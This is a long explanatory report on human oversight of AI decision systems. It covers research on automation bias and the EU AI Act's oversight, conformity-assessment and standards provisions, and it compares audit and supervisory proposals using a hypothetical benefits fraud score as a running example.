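Discrimination is harder for overseers to catch, because they may share the system's bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in an experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

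First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

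Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

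Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the professionals showed both. They overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences and let discriminatory advice influence them.

They had complete causal power and a warning about the bias, so two of the four conditions were at least partly met. But their incentives were a problem, because the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and nobody gave them the job of preventing discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer whose only task was to look for discrimination might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

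People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington hiring experiment than in the European experiment. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates for interview, and their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave people other reasons to disagree with the AI.

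It can also be unclear what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider may define fairness with a statistical measure, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and the judgement of courts. An overseer who accepts a hiring recommendation may be wrong by one standard but not the other, so nobody can say for certain whether automation bias caused an error.

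### Better results with AI

Some large studies report good results when people and AI work together. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two kinds of breast screening. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

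Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the improvement did not come from a lower threshold for suspecting cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

This is excellent evidence for using AI in breast screening, but it doesn't directly test oversight. No group had AI alone, so the trial can't separate what the radiologists' checks added from what the AI added. The result also doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. It is compatible with the *Radiology* experiment, because a system that is usually right can improve average results even if people accept most of its mistakes.

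*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. After ten months, the number of code changes per developer had nearly doubled, and the share of changes the company later reversed had not risen.

Quality may have held up because the automated reviewers were good, or because the AI wrote good code in the first place, rather than because human reviewers were coping well. Each human reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review had overtaken human review in coverage, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of reversals also reflects only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo.

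Human review of code has declined too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

A more direct test comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and other records about the family, so they could notice when a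 score didn't fit the case.

### What seems to help

EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations often make about oversight and shouldn't take for granted:

- **About the system:** It will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people and the system together:** Automation doesn't influence human judgement. A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. The person has the authority to disagree, and the tools to do so. Explanations improve oversight. People and machines work better together. Oversight can make up for a system's defects.
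- **About people:** They know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

Each of these can be true in a well-run organisation, and research on design gives some idea of how to make them so.

The Allegheny staff had independent information, which is probably the most useful thing an agency can give its caseworkers. Green and EDPS both report that asking people for their own judgement before they see the computer's can also help, because it makes them look at the case first. This takes longer and suits a benefit claim better than an emergency. Two people reviewing a decision will be more independent if neither knows what the other concluded.

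People can review cases more accurately when the relevant evidence is easy to find. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that pointed reviewers to relevant passages in the documents for court cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The reviewers were checking a creditor's paperwork, not the AI's work, but a fraud score could also come with links to the records behind it.

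Explanations have a more mixed record. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and simple explanations of wrong recommendations made their choices less accurate. It also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. This difference may be because explanations help when they make errors easier to verify, but do harm when they only make the recommendation sound convincing.

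*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, and wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. The workshops did not test whether these changes would help them catch more errors.

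Sterz and colleagues describe systems that narrow a person's choice to a short list of answers, built to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate. But when the list has only one answer, the system decides alone, so nobody reviews that answer even if it is wrong.

Airports regularly test luggage screeners by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images and telling the screeners at once whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare, and it also measures their performance. EDPS reports that Spanish police agreed with a domestic violence risk score 95% of the time, but an agreement rate can't measure how well they caught its errors.

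A benefits agency could test how often its caseworkers catch mistaken fraud flags by mixing 100 flags that it knows to be wrong into their files. If they cleared 60, the agency could be fairly confident that they catch between 50% and 70% of wrong flags. It would also need to include some known frauds, since caseworkers who cleared everyone would get a perfect score on the first 100. The test files would have to look ordinary, or the caseworkers would learn to recognise them and be careful only with those.

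## How is human oversight shown to conform to the law?

A benefits agency can test its caseworkers' oversight by mixing known errors into their files, but the AI Act doesn't clearly require such tests. The Act requires providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee, and deployers to appoint suitable people to oversee them. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider itself declares that the system complies, without any outside check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why it is hard to tell whether such a declaration is true.

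The hypothetical fraud score would count as high-risk because the Act's third annex lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim benefits. The annex also lists credit scoring. A provider can argue that a listed system is exempt from the requirements because it poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as both of these scores do.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

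1. **Design.** Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A fraud score that reached caseworkers as a bare number, with no link to the claim, would probably fail here.
2. **Aim.** Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A caseworker who treats every flag as proof of fraud is an obvious example of such misuse.
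3. **Measures.** Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded their own view, and tell the agency to limit how many files each caseworker handles in a day.
4. **Abilities.** The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. They should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state.
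5. **Two reviewers.** Some systems identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are the fields where such systems are most likely to be used.

The fourth paragraph mixes software functions with states of mind. An engineer can demonstrate an override button in a few minutes, but establishing whether someone understands a system's limits requires a psychologist. On automation bias, the paragraph mentions only awareness, and a person can be aware of the bias without resisting it.

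A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state, and what counts as safe depends on the system. If someone halts the fraud score, the safe state for claimants is that payments continue. A system that froze all 5,000 flagged payments when it stopped would do a great deal of harm, even though its stop button worked. Automatic controllers on a power grid can't simply stop, so a safe state there has to include something that takes over from them.

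The main uncertainty is whether a provider must show that overseers succeed or only that they have the means to. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph supports the stricter reading. So does Article 9, which requires providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. But the fourth paragraph requires only that the system "enable" its overseers, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could therefore argue that good tools and clear instructions are enough.

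### The people a deployer appoints

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In the benefits agency, a competent caseworker can tell an honest mistake on a form from a false statement. Caseworkers would learn in training that 88% of flags are wrong. A caseworker has authority if they can restore a payment without asking a manager who has a savings target. Support presumably includes enough time, although the article doesn't mention time.

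Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The German engineering association VDE lists two further duties under Article 26: making sure that input data is relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

Dividing the work between provider and deployer makes sense, because the provider knows the software and the deployer knows its own offices. But each can easily rely on the other's paperwork. Suppose the provider's instructions call for "careful review by trained staff", and the agency deploying the software trains its staff but gives them three minutes per file. The provider can point to its instructions and the agency to its training records, even though the caseworkers approve nearly everything.

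In July 2026, lawmakers weakened a related duty in Article 4. It had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers now have to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stricter duty in Article 26 still covers people who oversee high-risk systems.

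### When the duties begin

The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act shortly before that date and postponed them. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the slow creation of national authorities.

| System | When the requirements apply |
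|---|---|
| **New stand-alone systems, such as fraud scores and credit scores** | 2 December 2027 |
| **New systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2028 |
| **Older systems intended for public authorities** | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| **Other older systems** | Only once their design changes significantly |

"Older" here means on the market or in use before the relevant date. The date applies to the provider's launch of the type and model, so the provider can keep selling copies of an unchanged system afterwards. A credit agency that launches a scoring system in November 2027 could run it for many years without meeting the oversight requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

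This spares companies from rebuilding systems that already work, but it also gives them a reason to keep a poor design. If the credit agency redesigned its system so that lenders could question a score more easily, the whole system might become subject to the Act. It is unclear when retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design.

### Who declares that a system conforms

The provider of a fraud score or a credit score assesses its own system, under a procedure called internal control:

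1. It checks that its quality management, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the system, meets the requirements of Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation.

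The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years. Authorities can demand the documents later, but no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start don't count as substantial. A provider that described yearly retraining in its original file might never have to repeat the assessment, even if the score came to rely on quite different facts.

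Among stand-alone systems, only the assessment of biometric ones, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, can involve an outside body. A provider of remote identification software can assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these are missing, specifications that the Commission has adopted. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments.

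When AI is built into a product, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure for that product. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems.

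The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the ground that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while stand-alone AI systems pose different kinds of risk. This is fair, since someone who certifies lifts may know little about benefit claims. But it has the odd result that a face recognition system may need an outside assessment before anyone can buy it, while a credit-scoring system that affects millions of people does not.

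### Standards that don't exist yet

A provider doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if it does, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority would then need evidence to show that the oversight was inadequate. Without a standard, the provider has to show for itself that its oversight meets the legal requirements.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each published standard. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only after this citation.

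The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, so a supplier that follows it fully still has no presumption that caseworkers can oversee its fraud score.

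The standard for human oversight is not ready. VDE describes a planned standard, EN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but its drafters have since divided it. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1 now covers only logging and remains unpublished. Human oversight has moved to a new Part 3, EN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, issued a draft of Part 3 in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

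The draft's table of contents is already more specific than Article 14. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do when nobody could react in time, and what to do when overseers have too much work or conflicting duties. It also has a clause on awareness of automation bias, followed by one on testing for it. If the final version requires tests with real users, it will go well beyond the wording of the Act.

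But the draft is aimed mainly at organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same document. It may specify what a supplier should write in its instructions, but the agency still has to decide how many caseworkers to hire.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure to deal with the delays. Drafts normally go through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published, and give providers a presumption of conformity, while its drafters were still working on flaws pointed out in the enquiry.

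Who writes the standards also matters, because the standards will largely determine what effective oversight means in practice. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, argued that the public should know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent. The complaint also called for published minutes and a better balance of interests. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

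Guidelines from the Commission could fill some of the gap, though following them creates no presumption of conformity. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the high-risk requirements apply, and the 2026 amendment added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to what they must cover. The Commission had not yet issued these guidelines when the amendment passed in July, and the amendment set no deadline for them. It did set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on applying the Act together with product laws.

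### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use credit scores, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has six parts. The benefits agency would have to describe:

- how it will use the fraud score in its work
- how long and how often it will use the score
- which groups of people the score is likely to affect
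- what specific harms those people may suffer
- how it will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The agency must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market and update them when something changes. Public bodies also enter a summary in the EU database. Only the agency can answer some of these questions well, since the supplier may not know, for example, that one office has a three-month backlog. The article doesn't require the agency to test its caseworkers or get the authority's approval before it starts using the system.

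Operators of critical infrastructure remain exempt under the article's first paragraph. The 2026 regulation changed only the fourth and fifth paragraphs, which now let deployers refer to, or copy from, the data protection assessment they have already done, and require the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire that simplifies the task.

The exemption covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Exempting software that keeps a grid at 50 hertz is reasonable because it affects everyone the same way. The exemption makes less sense for software that helps choose which districts lose power in a shortage, since some residents may depend on medical equipment at home. The provider would still have to consider general risks to fundamental rights, but the grid operator, which knows the districts, would not have to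 do this assessment.

### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether oversight complies with the law. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. In the second, an experimenter has overseers work with the system for a set time and counts how many faulty outputs they notice and correct.

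Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an organisation can tick every item even if its overseers catch no problems. The list could also keep growing, for example to specify the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift they may work. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need people trained in research methods, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a new version of the software or a change of staff could invalidate an old result.

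The amount of testing needed to show that oversight meets a standard depends heavily on the system. Suppose a standard required caseworkers to clear more than half of the cases a system wrongly flags, and an agency's caseworkers clear 60% on average. In a test with 100 wrong flags, they would have to clear at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that they met the standard. They would do so only about 62% of the time, so an adequate team would often fail the test. With 400 wrong flags, they would need to clear at least 217 and would succeed 99% of the time.

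At 24 minutes per file, the larger test would take 160 hours, or 8% of the 2,000 hours that the caseworkers spend on reviews each year. The test also needs known frauds, which would take extra time. A large agency could spare the time. Such a test would be much harder for a small company, or for a system whose failures are too rare or dangerous to stage.

Some requirements, such as fairness, have no right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation explains afterwards why its approach was the best possible. Setting the criteria for compliance before testing would prevent much of this.

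They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient, because in the worst case the checklist gives a clear pass even though the overseer approves everything. It would be better to require an experiment wherever mistakes can make people lose their income or health, and whenever the logs show that reviewers almost never disagree with a system known to make many errors.

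### Documenting the fraud score

Manheim and Homewood offer a form with seven fields for recording each method of control or oversight. It is most useful when an organisation fills in a separate form for each method, because the gaps then become easier to see. The benefits agency might complete two of them like this:

| Field | Caseworker review | Comparison of districts |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | A caseworker reviews each flag before a payment stops | An analyst compares flags across districts |
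| **Time and type** | During use; control, sociotechnical | Afterwards; oversight, governance |
| **Risks addressed** | Honest people lose their income | Wrongful flags fall mainly on one district |
| **Human involvement** | In the loop | After the loop; can ask managers to suspend the score |
| **Conditions for it to work** | 24 minutes per file, bank statements, authority to overrule the score | Reliable records of which flags were wrong |
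| **How it can fail** | Automation bias, backlogs, frauds that nobody flagged | Misses patterns by age or sex; finds harm only after it happens |
| **Review plan** | Test with known errors twice a year and after retraining | Managers and an outside auditor check it every year |

Neither form covers the honest people who stop claiming. An agency that checked its forms against a full list of risks would notice this gap and have to find another method or admit that it had none.

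Manheim and Homewood say that, besides filling in the form, an organisation must argue that its methods are sufficient for the risk and let the public or an outside reviewer see the documentation. Otherwise, they say, nobody can tell its claims from "safety-washing", which gives people false assurance. They accept that some systems can't be meaningfully supervised, so no such argument will succeed for them.

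Their maturity model, which they adapted from one that Microsoft researchers published in 2023, grades organisations on five levels:

1. The organisation doesn't define its risks, measure its controls or publish anything about them.
2. It publicises some measures, but its view of the risks is patchy, and it often claims to have dealt with risks that it hasn't.
3. It publishes an accurate account of which measures address which risks, but doesn't monitor all the important ones.
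4. It also analyses trade-offs and publishes its measures along with the system, but only for some stages of the system's life or without continuous monitoring.
5. It covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have found in similar systems. It publishes its measures before even internal use, admits what it doesn't know and watches for new risks.

If the agency had only the two forms above and claimed that they made the score safe for claimants, it would be at level 2. It could reach level 3 by publishing the forms with a clear statement that it doesn't measure deterrence.

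The model's best feature is that agencies benefit from being candid, but none of its levels specifies how many errors overseers should catch, so an agency could move up by documenting a weak review more thoroughly. The higher levels also require publication, and a benefits agency has some reason to keep details from people who want to cheat. Having an independent body review those details would be a sensible substitute.

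### Three legal forms of overseer

A file that names a "human overseer" may still leave that person's job unclear. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), argues that research on oversight treats it as one general thing, when the law actually asks for people in three different positions. ADM stands for automated decision-making. In the case of the fraud score, the three might be:

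- **Final decision-maker:** a caseworker who decides whether to stop a payment and signs the decision. This is close to what the GDPR's Article 22 expects of a human reviewer.
- **System operator:** an analyst who monitors the score and can suspend it. Article 14's language of monitoring, intervening and stopping fits this role best.
- **Supply-chain input:** a contractor's employee who checks flags before the supplier delivers them to the agency. The agency buys this person's judgement as part of the product.

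Goldenfein distinguishes the three by how organisations arrange the work, because this affects how much freedom overseers have and who is held responsible for mistakes. The caseworker's name is on the decision, so a claimant knows whom to blame, perhaps unfairly. The claimant may never learn that the contractor's employee exists.

Goldenfein calls oversight a "managerial instrument" that organisations use to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. An agency might prefer to have a person sign off on the final decision because this shifts responsibility away from the managers who bought the scoring system. An auditor who knows this can ask better questions, such as who set the overseer's workload and who is liable if the overseer is wrong.

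Goldenfein also says studies consistently find that oversight doesn't improve a system's performance. This is too sweeping, since the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did catch faulty scores. But the claim supports auditing each arrangement separately, because a result about one kind of overseer may not apply to another.

### Humanwashing and the case for paperwork

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a human, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound good for the environment. They suggest questions for anyone who reads that a system has a "human in the loop". Does the person help to train the system or take part in its decisions? If they take part in decisions, what effect do they have, and what is the evidence? If the person has no evident effect, Wilson and colleagues regard the claim as probable humanwashing.

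A review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short of that standard when the AI was better than people, and to exceed it when the AI wasn't. The standard is demanding, because a combination can do better than unaided people and still do worse than the AI alone. Even so, a provider can't treat a person's presence as evidence that decisions have improved.

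Conformity procedures could encourage humanwashing. A provider that assesses itself against an unwritten standard has an incentive to list a reviewer, a training course and a stop button, and declare that its system complies. The CE marking may reassure buyers who don't know that only the provider has checked the system.

The best argument for written procedures is that they turn vague claims into ones people can disprove. Nobody can disprove "we take human oversight seriously", but if an agency promises in its file to spend 24 minutes per claim and the logs record three, an inspector has proof that the agency is not doing what it said. Regulators can't sit beside every caseworker, so they depend on such records. In the Amsterdam case, Uber lost partly because it could not show that its reviewers had any real influence. The Act also allows fines for giving authorities misleading information,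 although each country decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

A file can prove that an override function worked on the day of a test, that a named person completed a course, or that the supplier told the agency about the 88%. If it includes results from tests with planted errors, it can also give good evidence of how many wrong flags caseworkers catch, at least until the score or the staff change.

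A file can also document who chose to leave 1,760 honest people under suspicion to catch 540 frauds, and why. This gives claimants and members of parliament a basis for challenging the choice. But the file can't prove that the choice was right, and neither can a presumption of conformity, which concerns only whether the provider has met the legal requirements.

The Act's files also cover each system and organisation separately. A credit agency has a file for its score, and each lender that uses the score has its own impact assessment. Even if all these documents were complete and accurate, none would have to record how many creditworthy people had been refused by every lender.

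## Who can oversee an infrastructure as a whole?

Five lenders that use the same score may each lawfully refuse a creditworthy applicant and give a good explanation. None of the loan officers can see the pattern, just as a caseworker who reviews one benefit claim at a time can't see that a whole district is under suspicion. Someone further from the individual case has to look for such patterns. Proposals differ on who should do this and how to make sure they do it well.

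### Institutionalised distrust

In 2023, Laux proposed that designers of oversight should start by distrusting the overseers. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, because people can risk trusting a government if they can vote it out or take it to court.

Laux sorts overseers by their effect on the initial decision. First-degree overseers can change its outcome, like a caseworker who decides whether a flag will stop a payment, while second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards. At Facebook, the moderators who decide whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had taken down.

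Both kinds of overseer may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. For example, an auditor may go easy on a software company in the hope that it will hire them again. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six that address these problems:

| Principle | What it could mean for the fraud score |
|---|---|
| **Justification** | The agency shows that its caseworkers and auditors can do their jobs |
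| **Periodical mandates** | A new firm takes over the audit every three years |
| **Collective decisions** | Three caseworkers vote on difficult claims |
| **Limited powers** | No single body does all the overseeing, and auditors check each other |
| **Justiciability and accountability** | Claimants can appeal or sue when oversight fails |
| **Transparency** | The public learns what the reviewers do and how well they do it |

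Laux accepts that the principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years has less time to become friendly with the agency, but also less time to learn how the score works.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help either. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from a remote identification system, and Laux argues that two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgement. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers who settle disagreements by coin toss will still be right 80% of the time, while three who go with the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. The Act, however, requires both reviewers to agree on a match, so the second makes false matches rarer and missed ones more common. That trade-off is reasonable if a false match could lead to an arrest.

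Laux judges that the six principles help more reliably with bad incentives than with a lack of skill. The people in a well-designed institution can therefore be honest and still unable to tell which flags are wrong.

### Justifying an algorithm before using it

Green argues that human overseers miss errors, and that requiring them also helps institutions defend bad algorithms. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

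Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to answer four questions in a written report:

1. Does the use cross a red line, meaning that it would be unjust however accurate the algorithm was? Green puts police face recognition in this category.
2. How much discretion does the decision require? The more it requires, the less suitable an algorithm is.
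3. Is the algorithm trustworthy? The agency must have tested it for this particular task and opened it to inspection, and the standard rises with the stakes.
4. Is there evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that people make better decisions with the algorithm than without it?

The agency would then publish the report, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

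Under these rules, the benefits agency might get permission to use its score to decide which claims to check first, since this is mainly prediction. It would have more trouble justifying a score that stopped payments, because deciding whether a late form means fraud or a hospital stay requires discretion. The agency would also have to test before launch whether its caseworkers catch known errors.

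The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but a good tool might wait years for approval while the agency kept choosing claims by a worse method that nobody had ever had to justify. Laux supports testing oversight but warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. Even when a report shows how many wrong flags caseworkers clear, people may disagree about how many they should clear.

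### Who would have seen the people who stopped claiming?

Neither proposal would automatically have revealed the honest people whom the fraud score deterred, because they don't appear in any file, log or appeal. Three caseworkers voting on a case would see no more of these people than one caseworker would. Green's fourth question would lead the agency to test its caseworkers, but that test would only measure how they handle flags.

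Green's insistence on evidence before use gives the agency an opportunity to introduce the score in stages. It could randomly choose half of its districts to start using the score and have the other half wait a year. Each half would normally produce 50,000 claims. If the numbers vary only by chance, the two totals will rarely differ by more than about 620, so 1,500 fewer claims in the districts using the score would be strong evidence that it was keeping people from claiming.

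Some of the missing people might be fraudsters, whom the agency would be glad to lose. But each half normally contains only about 500 frauds, so at least 1,000 of the 1,500 missing claims must have been honest. Even if chance had exaggerated the gap, the number of missing honest claims would still be nearly 400.

Real districts differ for reasons other than chance, so the agency would need data from many districts, including figures from earlier years. People in the waiting districts might also hear about the investigations and stop claiming, which would make the gap look smaller. The comparison is still far better than no measurement, but it is possible only at the start, because once every district uses the score, there are none left to compare against.

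People outside the agency, such as debt advisers or food bank volunteers, would probably notice first. Under Laux's principle of transparency, they could learn that a new score existed and connect it with what they were hearing. But someone would also need a duty to listen to them and the power to investigate.

### Supervisors and the danger of capture

A public regulator is one candidate. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as governments giving regulatory staff both powers to gather information and considerable discretion. Bank supervisors are the most familiar example. An inspector who enforces a fixed rule can check whether a caseworker reviewed every flag, while a supervisor can also ask questions that no rule anticipated, such as why claims have fallen in one district.

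This gives officials a lot of power, sometimes with limited accountability. The article therefore defends supervision only where it can achieve the aim, no other kind of regulation can, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. It concludes that supervising companies that develop the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, meets these conditions.

Shared credit scores are also a good candidate for oversight as a whole. A supervisor could require all five lenders to hand over coded lists of the people they had refused, then match the lists to find those who couldn't borrow from any of them. No lender could do this alone, and a rule about each lender's error rate would miss the problem. The case is weaker for a single benefits agency, because a law requiring it to introduce the score in stages and publish the number of claims by district might be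 enough.

The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because supervisors depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later.

The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. In 2020, after two crashes had killed 346 people, a congressional committee criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. The difficulty is different at a benefits agency, where the same government may want savings from the fraud score and also appoint the people who supervise it.

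Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Laux's principles are useful here because rotating staff makes capture harder, and a second body could ask why warnings had gone unresolved.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

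Outside overseers depend on access to information and on the terms of that access, as a recent assessment of the AI company Anthropic illustrates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment but was allowed to use Anthropic's models for free.

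METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers.

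This is a plausible reason, and someone worried about the pace of AI might even welcome it. But readers can't check whether the evidence supports METR's estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

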